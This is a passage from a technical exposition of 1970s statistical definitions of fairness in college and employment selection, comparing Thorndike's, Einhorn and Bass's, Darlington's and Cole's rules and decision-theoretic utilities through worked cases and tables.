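A biased criterion records some group's performance as lower or higher than it really is, so the constant ratio rule gives that group too few or too many places. Suppose that in Case B instructors mark the minority down by 0.2 standard deviations. The minority's real average would then be −0.3 instead of the recorded −0.5, and its real base rate 38% instead of 31%. The rule would give the minority 16 places based on real performance, but gives it 13 based on the recorded grades.

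Unreliable grades contain random error, which favors the minority in Case B. If 36% of the variation in grades were random, real performance would vary less within each group than grades do, so the half-unit difference between the groups would separate them more. Only 27% of the minority would really reach the pass mark, and the rule would give them 12 places. The net effect of a poor criterion depends on which fault is larger, and institutions rarely know the size of either.

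### Einhorn and Bass's equal risk rule

Guion held that people with equal chances of success should have equal chances of being hired, and Einhorn and Bass turned this principle into a way of setting cutoffs. Because their calculation is based on chances of success, it uses both the regression line and the spread of outcomes around it.

Under their rule, the employer first decides how large a risk of failure it will tolerate, and then sets each group's cutoff at the score where the risk is exactly that large. If performance varies around the line with a standard deviation of σ, and Yₚ is the pass mark, the cutoff X* satisfies

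a + bX* = Yₚ + kσ

The left side is the predicted performance at the cutoff, and k is the number of standard deviations by which it must exceed the pass mark. The value of k is about 0.5 for a 30% risk (Cole's example) and about 1 for a 15% risk (Su's example).

The college from the first section shows how this affects the cutoffs. Both groups share the prediction line Ŷ = 0.8 + 0.003X, and the pass mark is a C average, 2.0. Grades vary around the line with a standard deviation of 0.5 in one group and 0.8 in the other.

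| Tolerated risk of failure | Cutoff, spread of 0.5 | Cutoff, spread of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 573 | 676 |
| 30% | 487 | 540 |
| 50% | 400 | 400 |
| 60% | 358 | 332 |

The regression definition permits one cutoff here because the lines coincide, but the equal risk rule makes a careful college set a higher cutoff for the group whose grades are harder to predict. Cole's complaint that applicants are disadvantaged by a weakness in the test therefore applies to this rule as well as to the regression definition. She called the rule the employer's model because the employer sets the risk.

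When the accepted risk of failure is below 50%, the extra spread counts against the group, because its members need a predicted score further above the pass mark. Above 50% the effect reverses. A college willing to admit applicants who will probably fail has reason to prefer the more variable group, because more of its low scorers will succeed. Colleges with far more applicants than places will seldom accept that much risk.

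A test that predicts poorly usually has a flatter regression line and a wider spread around it, and the two effects add up. In the example of unequal validity above, with the same 100 places, the equal risk rule sets the cutoffs at 0.72 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. The minority gets five places, compared with seven under the regression definition and 20 under Thorndike's rule, although the two groups are equally able.

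In Case B the spread around the line, and so the margin kσ, is the same in both groups. Everyone therefore needs the same predicted performance, as under the regression definition, and because both groups share one line, they also share one cutoff. Su notes that the two rules select the same people whenever the spread is equal, even if the groups' lines have different slopes. Cole adjusted the risk until the 100 places were full, which gives the cutoff of 0.71 and a 34% risk. An employer that insisted on a 30% risk would raise the cutoff to 0.91 and leave 24 places empty.

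The equal risk rule therefore accepts the result that Cleary's critics complained of. The rule equalizes one kind of error risk, the share of failures among people with a given score, whereas the false positive rate is the share selected among people who would fail. Hutchinson and Mitchell's description conflates these two quantities.

Su also shows that the equal risk rule minimizes the total number of selection errors. To see this for a fixed number of places, let T be the number of people selected who succeed. In Case B the college wrongly admits 100 − T people and wrongly rejects 231 − T, for a total of 331 − 2T errors. This total is smallest when T is largest, which happens when the places go to the people with the best chances of success. Among the 500 applicants, the single cutoff produces about 178 errors and Thorndike's rule about 180. This count ignores which group the errors fall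 on. The regression definition has a similar property, since separate prediction lines give the selected people the highest possible average performance.

### Equal risk at the cutoff and equal success on average

The equal risk rule concerns the last person accepted in each group. An employer could also look at everyone it hired and ask whether the same share of each group succeeded. Linn (1973) discussed this kind of equality in *Fair Test Use in Selection*, though Hutchinson and Mitchell say he did not advocate it. He attributed it to Guion and to Einhorn and Bass, which Petersen and Novick said in 1976 seemed to be a misattribution.

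The two standards conflict in Case B. The single cutoff satisfies Einhorn and Bass exactly, but the success rates among the selected are 76% and 74%. To equalize these rates, the college would have to raise the minority's cutoff to about 0.88 and lower the majority's to about 0.70. The minority would then get three places instead of four. A minority applicant with a score of 0.80 and a 68% chance of success would lose out to a majority applicant with a score of 0.70 and a 66% chance. Einhorn and Bass, like Guion, set out to prevent this kind of unequal treatment.

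The confusion persisted when Lewis listed an "equal probability model" under Einhorn and Bass's names but defined it by the success rate among everyone selected. She tested it on computer-generated data alongside Thorndike's rule and the rule that capable applicants should have equal chances of selection. She randomly assigned 100 people from each of 100 samples of 1,000 to a "minority", so any difference between the groups was due to chance. The measures for the two groups still differed by as much as 20%.

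Lewis found no statistical reason to prefer one of the three rules. Both groups came from the same population, so her design could not have shown how the rules differ when base rates differ. Her results do show that with only 100 minority applicants, an employer could not distinguish the gap between 76% and 74% from sampling error.

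## Darlington's four definitions and Cole's equal chance for the successful

*Another Look at "Culture Fairness"* (1971), by the psychologist Richard Darlington, appeared directly after Thorndike's article in the Journal of Educational Measurement. Darlington wrote the rival definitions in a single notation, found that they contradict one another in almost every practical situation, and concluded that choosing among them was a matter of policy. Nancy Cole, whose figures for Case B appear throughout the preceding sections, made such a choice in her 1972 report and a 1973 article in the same journal. She held that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group.

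### Fairness as a correlation between group and test

Darlington treated group membership as a variable C, which is 0 for a minority applicant and 1 for a majority applicant. Its correlation with the test score, r_CX, grows with the gap between the groups' average scores, and its correlation with the criterion, r_CY, grows with the gap between their average performance. The validity, r_XY, is calculated over both groups together. Each definition of fairness then specifies the value r_CX must have, given r_CY and r_XY.

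Hutchinson and Mitchell list the four values Darlington compared. The right-hand columns below show these values for tests of different validity when r_CY is 0.2, as in his graph.

| Definition | Required r_CX | r_XY = 0.2 | r_XY = 0.5 | r_XY = 0.7 | r_XY = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | r_CY / r_XY | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Thorndike's | r_CY | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Equal scores for equal performers | r_CY × r_XY | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
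| Equal average scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Cleary's definition, group membership adds nothing to the prediction of performance for someone whose score the institution already knows. A partial correlation expresses this. It is the correlation that remains between two variables after removing the linear effect of a third. For group and performance, with the test score held fixed, it is

r_CY·X = (r_CY − r_CX × r_XY) / √((1 − r_CX²)(1 − r_XY²))

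This is zero when r_CY = r_CX × r_XY, so r_CX must equal r_CY / r_XY.

Equal scores for equal performers means that group membership adds nothing to the prediction of the test score for someone whose performance is known. The test and the criterion trade places in the formula:

r_CX·Y = (r_CX − r_CY × r_XY) / √((1 − r_CY²)(1 − r_XY²))

The partial correlation between group and test score, with the criterion held constant, is zero when r_CX = r_CY × r_XY. Thorndike's condition, r_CX = r_CY, can be explained without a partial correlation. It holds when the groups are the same number of standard deviations apart on the test as on the criterion.

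Case B nearly matches the column for a validity of 0.5. Its correlations are 0.196 between group and performance, 0.528 between test and performance, and 0.371 between group and test. Since 0.196/0.528 = 0.371, the correlation between group and test is exactly what Cleary's definition requires. If the groups' performance and the validity of 0.5 within each group stay the same and only the gap between average test scores changes, Cleary's definition requires a gap of one standard deviation, Thorndike's requires half a standard deviation, and the definition based on equal scores for equal performers requires a quarter.

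The definitions also differ in which error must be unrelated to group. With every variable in standard deviation units, the error in Cleary's definition is Y − r_XY × X, the difference between a person's performance and the performance predicted from the score. In Thorndike's it is X − Y. In equal scores for equal performers it is X − r_XY × Y, the difference between a person's score and the score expected from the performance. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that Darlington found errors uncorrelated with group only under equal scores for equal performers, and they describe these as errors in estimating performance from the score. Algebraically, that property belongs to Cleary's definition, so Darlington presumably meant errors in estimating the score from performance.

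### The conflict between the definitions

Cleary's value equals Thorndike's only if r_CY / r_XY = r_CY, which requires either perfect validity or no correlation between group and performance. Thorndike's value equals the value for equal performers under the same two conditions. A perfect test reproduces any group difference in performance, so r_CX is then 0.2, whereas equal average scores require it to be zero. Su describes perfect validity as an exception for all four definitions, but it reconciles only three of them unless the groups also perform equally well.

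The definitions disagree more when the test is weaker. As validity falls, Cleary's definition allows the test to separate the groups more sharply, while equal scores for equal performers allows less separation. At a validity of 0.2, Cleary's value for the correlation between test score and group reaches 1, so the only "test" that meets the definition is group membership. A college that predicted grades from race alone would predict each group's average, so it would make no consistent error for either race. At a validity below 0.2, no test could satisfy the definition, because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

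Thorndike's value is the geometric mean of the other two (the square root of their product), so it always lies between them. Darlington did not see this as a reason to recommend it, and remarked that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

The results for correlations do not hold exactly for decisions made with a cutoff. Suppose the groups in Case B differ by half a standard deviation, Thorndike's value, on both the test and the criterion. A single cutoff of 0.76 then fills the 100 places and admits 22% of the majority and 10% of the minority. The same percentages would perform at 0.76 or above, so selection rates match base rates if the college sets its pass mark at 0.76. At Case B's pass mark of 0, the base rates are 50% and 31%, so the constant ratio rule fails.

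A correlation with group membership also reflects only differences between averages. In Cole's Case C, the two groups have the same average score and the same average performance, so r_CX and r_CY are both zero and all four definitions hold. But the test's validity is 0.7 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority. Among people who score one standard deviation above average, majority applicants perform 0.7 of a standard deviation above average and minority applicants 0.2. A common regression line would overpredict for the minority's high scorers and underpredict for its low scorers, which violates Cleary's definition as she stated it. Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that Darlington's formulas are valid only if group, score and performance jointly follow a normal distribution. Group membership has only two values, so this condition cannot hold, and the formulas are best read as statements about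 average differences.

### Darlington's proposal to select on Y − kC

Darlington rejected all four definitions. He urged people to stop talking publicly about "cultural fairness" and to talk instead about "culture optimality", which splits the problem into two questions. The first is how much performance an institution is willing to give up to select more members of a group, which is a subjective question of policy. The second is how well a test predicts the outcome the institution wants once it has settled that policy. This is an empirical question, and testing specialists can try to improve the prediction.

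The institution sets its policy as a number, k, by deciding that a minority member who performs at level Y is as desirable as a majority member who performs at Y + k. It then replaces the criterion Y with Y − kC, which subtracts k from every majority member's performance, and selects the applicants with the highest predicted values of the new criterion. If k is zero and the groups share a regression line, the procedure reduces to the regression definition.

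To find the cutoffs, the institution fits one equation to both groups together:

predicted (Y − kC) = c + dX + eC

The last applicant accepted in each group must have the same predicted value. Let X₁ be the minority's cutoff and X₂ the majority's. C is 0 for the minority and 1 for the majority, so c + dX₁ = c + dX₂ + e, and therefore X₂ = X₁ − e/d.

Cole worked this out for k = 0.5. In Case B the equation is 0.5X − 0.5C, so the majority's cutoff must be one standard deviation above the minority's. Cutoffs of 0.84 for the majority and −0.16 for the minority fill the 100 places and admit 20% of each group. Because the regression line has a slope of 0.5, a bonus of half a unit of performance equals a full unit of test score. With a flatter line, the same k would put the cutoffs further apart.

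Su pointed out that a bonus of this kind amounts to the equal risk rule with a lower pass mark for the minority. In Case B the last majority applicant accepted has a 69% chance of performing above 0, and the last minority applicant has a 69% chance of performing above −0.5. The equivalence does not hold when the regression lines have different slopes, because Darlington's single equation averages the slopes. When Su repeated the calculation with a separate equation for each group, keeping k at 0.5, the minority's places fell from 41 to 26 in Case C and rose from 3 to 9 in Case E, where the test predicts better for the minority. The number of minority places therefore depends a good deal on the statistical procedure, as well as on the policy choice of k.

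Cole grouped Darlington's proposal with fixed quotas, under which an institution decides beforehand what share of its places each group will get. She thought both could be useful where social values call for favoring a group, but objected that they start from favoritism and may lose sight of the criterion. This matters because when people are selected and then fail, they have spent effort and the institution has spent money.

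### The conditional probability rule

Cole started from applicants who could do the work. An institution can't accept them all, because it has too few places and can't identify them all in advance, but it can estimate their chance of being selected under a given procedure from past experience. Two applicants who would both succeed may have different chances because they belong to different groups. Cole wanted to remove this unfairness, and she considered her rule a refinement of Thorndike's. Thorndike had compared the number of people selected with the number who would succeed. Cole replaced the first number with the number of selected people who would succeed.

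In her notation the rule is

Pr₁{X > X₁ | Y > Yₚ} = Pr₂{X > X₂ | Y > Yₚ}

The upright bar means "given that". Each side is the probability that a person in the group scores above the group's cutoff, given that this person would perform above the pass mark Yₚ. That probability is the true positive rate. Cole called her rule the equal opportunity model, and machine learning researchers later named the same condition equality of opportunity.

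Finding the cutoffs takes trial and error. A group's true positive rate is the share of the group that would clear both thresholds, divided by its base rate. In Case B the base rates are 50% for the majority and 30.85% for the minority, so the share of the majority that clears both thresholds must be 1.62 times the minority's share. A first guess might use the minority cutoff of 0.11 from the constant ratio rule. About 8.5% of the minority would then clear both thresholds, so 1.62 × 8.5%, or 13.7%, of the majority must do so too. According to tables of the bivariate normal distribution, this requires a majority cutoff of about 0.95. These cutoffs fill only 82 places, so the college has to lower them together. It fills all 100 places with cutoffs of −0.02 for the minority and 0.81 for the majority.

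| Case B, conditional probability rule | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.81 | −0.02 |
| Selection rate | 20.9% | 16.4% |
| Places | 84 | 16 |
| Chance of success at the cutoff | 68% | 50% |
| Success rate among the selected | 78% | 61% |
| True positive rate | 32% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 9% | 9% |

Under the single cutoff, capable majority applicants had a 37% chance of admission and capable minority applicants a 10% chance. Under Cole's rule, both have a 32% chance, and the expected number of successful students falls only from 76 to 75. The false positive rates are also nearly equal, although the rule does not require this and they differ clearly in Cole's Cases C, D and E. Since the base rates differ, the identity between the error rates then implies that the success rates among those selected must be unequal. An admitted minority student has a 39% chance of failing,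 compared with 22% for an admitted majority student.

Unlike the constant ratio rule, which a lottery can satisfy, Cole's rule requires a college to admit more minority applicants if it selects them carelessly. If the college drew lots among its minority applicants, it would have to admit 28 of them, because a lottery is no more likely to pick capable applicants than others. If it chose by test score, it would need to admit only 16. This supports Cole's claim that tests remain important under her rule.

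In a footnote, Cole observed that her rule satisfies Darlington's condition r_CX = r_CY × r_XY and gives it a different rationale. The match is close but inexact, because Darlington's condition equalizes the groups' chances at each level of performance, while Cole's rule equalizes their overall chances among applicants above the pass mark. In Case B, Darlington's condition requires the groups to be a quarter of a standard deviation apart on the test. Two people with the same performance would then have the same chance of clearing a common cutoff. But among applicants above the pass mark, those from the majority perform better on average, so 33% of them would get in, compared with 30% of those from the minority.

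Darlington's condition also describes the test, whereas Cole's rule describes how an institution uses it. Flaugher (1973), in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, explained the models of Cleary, Cole, Thorndike and Darlington to nontechnical readers and distinguished the test from its use. "Test bias", he noted, usually refers to the content of the questions, and an institution can use a biased test fairly or an unbiased test unfairly.

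Cole's Case A, in which the minority scores lower but performs equally well, is an example of fair use. A single cutoff would admit 37% of the capable majority applicants and 8% of the capable minority applicants. Cutoffs one standard deviation apart would admit 31% of the capable applicants in each group and satisfy the regression definition, the equal risk rule, the constant ratio rule and the conditional probability rule.

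### Five cases compared

Cole considered Case A very rare and the patterns in her other four cases more common. In each case, 400 majority and 100 minority applicants compete for 100 places, and half of the majority applicants would succeed if selected. The validities and base rates come from Su's reconstruction, and the number of places that go to the minority follows from the cutoffs Su computed. "Darlington" means selection on Y − kC with k = 0.5, using one equation for both groups.

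| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D | Case E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, majority | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Validity, minority | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Minority base rate | 50% | 31% | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| Minority places: regression definition | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Minority places: equal risk | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Minority places: Darlington | 46 | 20 | 41 | 5 | 3 |
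| Minority places: constant ratio | 20 | 13 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Minority places: conditional probability | 20 | 16 | 27 | 17 | 10 |

The contrast is sharpest in Case D. Of the 100 minority applicants, 15.9% could succeed, yet the regression definition admits no minority applicants. Their average performance is one standard deviation below the majority's, and the test predicts performance too weakly for a high score to close the gap. Even a minority applicant who scores three standard deviations above the group's average has a predicted performance only 0.2 standard deviations above the majority's average, and the college requires 0.4. The conditional probability rule gives the minority 17 places, compared with five under Darlington's procedure, which explicitly favors the minority.

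In Case E the test predicts better for the minority than for the majority. The regression definition still gives the minority only two places, because the minority's average performance is again a full standard deviation lower. Capable majority applicants then have a 35% chance of admission, and capable minority applicants 8%. As Cole noted, better prediction for the minority therefore does not guarantee equal chances.

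The adjustment in Cole's rule varies a good deal from case to case. Darlington's k can measure it as the predicted performance of the last majority applicant accepted minus that of the last minority applicant accepted. In Case B, this difference is 0.42 standard deviations of the criterion under Cole's rule, compared with 0 under the single cutoff and 0.34 under the constant ratio rule. Cole's rule gives a difference of 0 in Case A, 0.52 in Cases C and E, and 1.1 in Case D. An institution that adopts Cole's rule never has to name a value of k, but it makes the same decisions as one whose k changes with the data. Darlington wanted institutions to state the size of the adjustment openly.

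### The cost of poor prediction

In Case C the two groups are equally able and score equally well, but the test predicts grades poorly for the minority. Under the regression definition, the college admits 43% of the capable majority applicants and 1% of the capable minority applicants. Even minority applicants with high scores do not have high predicted grades, because their scores are only weakly related to their grades. The weak test therefore harms applicants, and Cole thought they would rightly blame the institution for failing to find a better one.

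Under Cole's own rule, the same weakness in the test favors the minority. The college admits 27% of the minority and 18% of the majority, so that a third of the capable people in each group get in. When a test identifies a group's capable people poorly, the college has to admit more of that group to reach the same share of them. Cole wanted this burden to fall on the institution, which chooses the test and can look for another. Her rule also lets the institution use a different predictor for each group.

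Cole judged the drop in the expected success rate acceptable. In her tables, the rate for everyone selected in Case C is 88% under the equal risk rule and 81% under the conditional probability rule. Direct calculation gives a slightly smaller drop, from 87% to 82%. In Case D, the rate falls from 81% to 75%.

These overall rates hide a larger difference between the groups because the majority holds most of the places. The table shows that difference for the conditional probability rule.

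| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D | Case E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, both groups | 31% | 32% | 33% | 35% | 32% |
| Success rate among selected majority | 78% | 78% | 91% | 83% | 72% |
| Success rate among selected minority | 78% | 61% | 60% | 33% | 53% |

In Case D, about 11 of the 17 minority students admitted would fail. When discussing quotas and Darlington's proposal, Cole warned that an institution must weigh the good of selecting people against the harm of failure on a large scale, and that warning also applies to her own rule here. She described equal opportunity as the opportunity to succeed and not the opportunity to fail, but the college can't tell which students will succeed, so it gives all 17 both opportunities.

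The rule also does not equalize admission rates among applicants who would fail. In Case C the college admits 22% of the minority applicants who would fail and 3% of the majority applicants who would fail. Whether this favors the minority depends on how much failing harms a student. A term at a cheap public college may do little harm, but a student who leaves an expensive program with debts might have preferred rejection.

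The minority has the same base rate in Cases D and E, but the test's validity for the minority rises from 0.4 in D to 0.6 in E, while its validity for the majority falls by the same amount. Cole's conditional probability rule gives the minority 17 places in Case D and 10 in Case E, but admits almost the same number of capable minority students, between five and six in D and about five in E. Most of the seven extra places in Case D go to students who would fail. An institution that wants to satisfy the rule with fewer failures therefore has a strong reason to improve its test for the group whose performance it predicts badly.

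Cole accepted that an institution investing a great deal of money or time in each person would naturally look for those most likely to succeed, which the regression definition and the equal risk rule allow it to do. Where the investment is modest, especially in public colleges and government agencies, she found it hard to argue that the institution's claim to successful students or employees outweighs a capable applicant's claim to an equal chance. She therefore recommended her equal-chance rule for wide use in college admissions and hiring.

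### What happens when the groups trade places

Cole exchanged the two groups' data in all five cases, as she did in Case B. In Case A, the exchange merely swaps the two cutoffs, and each group again gets a selection rate of 20%, except under Darlington's proposal, which gives the minority even more places than before. In the other cases, the minority now scores or performs better, or has the more valid test. Su's cutoffs give these numbers of minority places:

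| Data reversed | Regression definition | Constant ratio | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | 46 | 29 | 24 |
| Case C | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Case D | 74 | 44 | 24 |
| Case E | 67 | 44 | 34 |

The order is now reversed, with the regression definition giving the minority the most places and Cole's rule giving it the fewest. In reversed Case D, a college following the regression definition would admit 74% of the minority and about 6% of the majority, although 16% of the majority could succeed. By Cole's standard, this is unfair to the majority, and her rule corrects it. In reversed Case B, the difference in predicted performance between the last applicants accepted from each group is again 0.42, but it now favors the majority.

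The rule therefore has no built-in preference for minorities. It lowers the relative standing of whichever group has the higher scores or the better predictions. Su reports that Petersen and Novick counted this as a defect in 1974. They argued that if Japanese or Chinese Americans are the minority and white Americans the majority, Thorndike's and Cole's rules give the majority the lower cutoff and make access harder for the minority. The objection is serious for anyone who wants a fairness rule to compensate disadvantaged groups. Cole, however, had defended her rule on the ground that every capable applicant has the same claim to an equal chance, whether in the smaller group or the larger one.

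## Replies from decision theory and ethics

The March 1976 issue of the Journal of Educational Measurement was entirely about fairness in selection. By then the field had several incompatible rules and no agreed way to choose among them. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick argued that Cole's rule and Thorndike's were logically unsound. Other writers between 1975 and 1977 argued that every rule contains unstated value judgments, and that an institution should state its values openly and calculate its cutoffs from them.

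### The objection from rejected applicants

An institution that decides whom to select also decides whom to reject. Petersen and Novick therefore thought that a fairness rule for selected or successful people should still hold when restated for rejected or failing people, which gives the rule's converse.

Thorndike's rule makes each group's selections proportional to the number of its members who would succeed, and in Case B the ratio of selections to potential successes is 0.43 in both groups. The converse rule makes each group's rejections proportional to the number who would fail. The constant ratio cutoffs reject 78.4% of the majority, where 50% of all members would fail, and 86.7% of the minority, where 69% would fail. The ratios of rejections to potential failures are 1.57 for the majority and 1.25 for the minority, so by the converse rule the college has been too hard on the majority.

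If the college followed the converse instead, it would divide its 400 rejections between the groups in proportion to the number of applicants in each who would fail. The minority has 69 of the 269 such applicants, so its share would be 103 rejections, but it has only 100 applicants. The closest the college could come is to admit no minority applicants, whereas Thorndike's rule gives them 13 places.

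A little algebra shows when the two versions agree. Under Thorndike's rule each group's selection rate is the same multiple k of its base rate. The converse then requires

(1 − kp₁)/(1 − p₁) = (1 − kp₂)/(1 − p₂)

which simplifies to (k − 1)(p₁ − p₂) = 0. Either the base rates are equal, or k is 1 and each group's selection rate equals its base rate. The proposal to set "acceptable" performance at the level that as many applicants could reach as there are places makes k equal to 1, which is why it escapes the objection.

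Cole's rule comes much closer to satisfying its converse, which requires that applicants who would fail have the same chance of rejection in every group. In Case B, her cutoffs reject 91% of these applicants in both groups. The rates nearly match because the test's validity is 0.5 in each group. Applicants who would succeed outscore those who would fail by an average of 0.80 standard deviations in the majority and 0.82 in the minority. Because these gaps are so similar, cutoffs that admit equal shares of the applicants who would succeed also admit nearly equal shares of those who would fail.

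The match disappears when the test's validity differs between groups. In Case C, where the test is much more valid for the majority, the minority gets 27 places under Cole's rule and 8 under its converse.

| Rule, applied to Case B | Quantity the rule equalizes | Value in both groups | Converse, majority | Converse, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio | Selected ÷ would succeed | 0.43 | 1.57 | 1.25 |
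| Conditional probability | Share selected among those who would succeed | 32% | 91% | 91% |
| Equal success rate | Share who succeed among the selected | 76% | 58% | 71% |
| Equal risk | Chance of success at the cutoff | 66% | 34% | 34% |

The equal success rate in the third row also fails, because 58% of rejected majority applicants would fail, compared with 71% of rejected minority applicants. The equal risk rule always passes, since an applicant's chance of failure is one minus the chance of success. The regression definition also always passes, because a line with no consistent error in predicting good performance has none in predicting bad performance.

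The objection is stronger against Thorndike than against Cole. Thorndike compared shares of places with shares of capable people and gave no reason why shares of rejections should matter less. Cole had a reason to treat acceptance and rejection differently. In her view, applicants who could do the work have a right to an equal chance of acceptance, but people who would fail have no matching right to equal rejection. Anyone who cares about both kinds of equality can require both. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Petersen and Novick were the first to consider that combined condition, though only to explore it.

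Su also reports an objection that Petersen and Novick made in 1974, that the rules of Thorndike and Cole use the wrong conditional probability. An admissions officer knows an applicant's score but not how the applicant will perform, so the useful figure is the chance of success given the score. Cole uses the chance of selection given success, but the officer can't know who will succeed. This is a good point about how to judge a single application. But a cutoff applies to all the applications, and the share of capable people it will turn away is one of its foreseeable effects. Doctors judge a screening test partly by the share of sick people it detects, although they don't know beforehand who is sick.

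### Differences instead of ratios

Thirty years later, in the same journal, Cahan and Gamliel's *Definition and measurement of selection bias* (2006) attributed Thorndike's problem to his use of ratios. If a college accepts 10% of one group and 20% of another, the acceptance rates are in the ratio 1 to 2, but the rejection rates, 90% and 80%, are in the ratio 9 to 8. Adjusting the cutoffs cannot remove this asymmetry. The difference between the groups, however, is ten percentage points for both acceptances and rejections.

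Cahan and Gamliel therefore replaced the constant ratio with a constant difference. They recommended it both for institutions with a fixed number of places and for "n-free selection", their term for accepting everyone who qualifies.

If the repaired rule means that selection rates should differ by as many percentage points as base rates do, the gap in Case B must be 19 points. The college then admits 23.8% of the majority and 4.7% of the minority, which gives the minority five places, compared with four under the single cutoff and 13 under the constant ratio rule. The repaired rule is consistent, but it loses almost all the benefit of Thorndike's rule for capable minority applicants. With fewer than 77 places, the college could not follow it at all, because the majority's selection rate would be below 19% and the minority's would have to be negative.

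### Values for the four outcomes

Petersen and Novick wanted to replace rules about groups with an explicit calculation of benefits and harms. Personnel psychologists already had methods for such calculations. In an Air Force review, *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection*, Roach (1984) counted sixteen models since 1939 for calculating the utility, or value, of a selection procedure. The most important came from Hubert Brogden, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser. Cronbach and Gleser argued in a 1957 book that nobody can state the value of a test without specifying the decision, the value of its outcomes and the cost of testing.

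Alan Gross and Wen-huey Su applied this idea to fairness in 1975 in *Defining a "Fair" or "Unbiased" Selection Model*, and Su developed it in her dissertation. The institution assigns a value to each of the four outcomes of selection. Only two differences between these values affect its decisions. Let G be the amount by which admitting a person who would succeed is better than rejecting that person, and let L be the amount by which rejecting a person who would fail is better than admitting that person. If an applicant's chance of success is q, admission is worth, on average,

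qG − (1 − q)L

more than rejection. This is positive when q is greater than L/(G + L). An employer who thinks a bad hire costs twice as much as a good hire gains should require a 67% chance of success. If the two matter equally, 50% is enough.

This threshold applies when the institution can accept everyone who meets it. Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection*, dealt with this situation and with selection for a limited number of places. When places are limited, the last person admitted from each group must add the same expected value, or the institution could gain by exchanging one for another:

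q₁(G₁ + L₁) − L₁ = q₂(G₂ + L₂) − L₂

Group 1 is the minority and group 2 the majority. If the institution uses the same G and L for both groups, this equation reduces to q₁ = q₂, which is Einhorn and Bass's equal risk rule. Cutoffs that correspond to different chances of success for the two groups imply that the institution values outcomes differently depending on the group.

Under Cole's rule in Case B, the last minority applicant admitted has about a 50% chance of success, and the last majority applicant has a 68% chance. If the college sets G and L at 1 for the majority and L at 1 for the minority, the equation gives G₁ = 2q₂/q₁ − 1, or about 1.7. The college is acting as if turning away a capable minority applicant were 1.7 times as bad as turning away a capable majority applicant. The same cutoffs would also suit a college that valued capable applicants equally but thought a minority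 student's failure only about a quarter as bad as a majority student's, so the cutoffs alone can't show which view a college holds.

The same calculation for Cole's five cases, using the cutoffs that Su lists, gives these values of G₁ when the other three quantities are 1:

| Implied value of admitting a capable minority applicant | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D | Case E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
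| Equal risk | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Regression definition | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Constant ratio | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Conditional probability | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.2 |

Su objects mainly to the values in the last two rows. A college that adopts Thorndike's or Cole's rule never chooses these values. They depend on the validity of its test and the performance of its applicants, and they may conflict with its aims. When the two groups in Case D trade places, Cole's rule implies a value of about −0.3, which treats admitting a capable minority applicant as a loss. Alternatively, the rule can be read as treating a minority student's failure as about four times as bad as a majority student's. No college is likely to hold either view.

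However, someone who follows Cole's rule need not be maximizing a value. Keeping a promise can require more sacrifice on some days than on others without any change in the person's values. If capable applicants have a right to an equal chance, the numbers in the table measure how much a college gives up to respect that right in different circumstances. A college can still use Su's calculation to find out how much it would give up, which it can't learn from Cole's rule alone.

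A college can prefer Cole's cutoffs to a single cutoff without thinking them the best possible. In Case B, replacing the single cutoff with Cole's moves 12 places to the minority, and the college gains seven capable minority students and loses eight capable majority students. If the college also counts the additional student who would fail, the exchange is worthwhile when G₁ is above about 1.4. But Cole's cutoffs are the best choice only if G₁ is about 1.7, so a college with a value of 1.5 should adjust its cutoffs somewhat less than Cole recommends.

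In the March 1976 issue, Cole, Richard Sawyer and James Cole published *Utilities and the Issue of Fairness in a Decision Theoretic Model for Selection*, which describes a conflict between individual parity, meaning equal treatment for people with equal predictions, and group parity, meaning equal selection for equal success. Procedures that maximize the number of successes do not provide equal opportunity.

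### Who sets the values

Su concluded that "a universal procedure for fair selection can never exist". She argued that people will consider a procedure fair if they agree with the values behind it, and may call it unfair if they don't. The most an institution can do is choose its values and then find the cutoffs that best serve them.

Assigning values to outcomes makes the disagreement explicit, which the earlier rules had not done. But it makes fairness depend on the preferences of whoever assigns the values, and the people affected by a decision rank its outcomes differently. Su observed that an institution generally prefers to reject an applicant who would fail, while the applicant may prefer to be admitted. She suggested that committees of faculty and students should set the values in education, and joint committees of personnel staff and management in business. She did not include applicants,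 who lose the most from a false negative.

Such values are also hard to quantify. Su expected people to contradict themselves when they gave their judgments repeatedly, and she suggested methods from the psychology of perception to make the judgments more reliable. Roach reports that even Cronbach and Gleser considered estimating costs the "Achilles' heel" of their approach, and that this difficulty limited its use. A college might find it easier to say that it wants equal chances for capable applicants than to say whether G₁ is 1.4 or 1.7.

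The simple version of the method, like the rules of Thorndike, Einhorn and Bass, and Cole, counts only success and failure. The regression definition uses the whole range of performance, so its row in the table above differs slightly from 1 in some cases.

Su tested how far the choice of values affects selection in 1,458 hypothetical situations, with a minority that made up 30% of the applicants. She used six sets of values. The first counted the groups equally. The last doubled the loss from rejecting a capable minority applicant and halved the loss from admitting a minority applicant who would fail, relative to the losses for majority applicants. Raising the first loss or lowering the second made the minority's selection rate exceed the majority's in more situations. The result also depended on the validity of the test, the base rates and the number of places. Two colleges with identical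 values may therefore select different shares of their minority applicants, so comparing selection rates alone would not show that they share the same policy.

### Individualism and quotas

In *Critical Analysis of the Statistical and Ethical Implications of Various Definitions of Test Bias* (1976), the industrial psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt describe three ethical positions that cannot all be satisfied.

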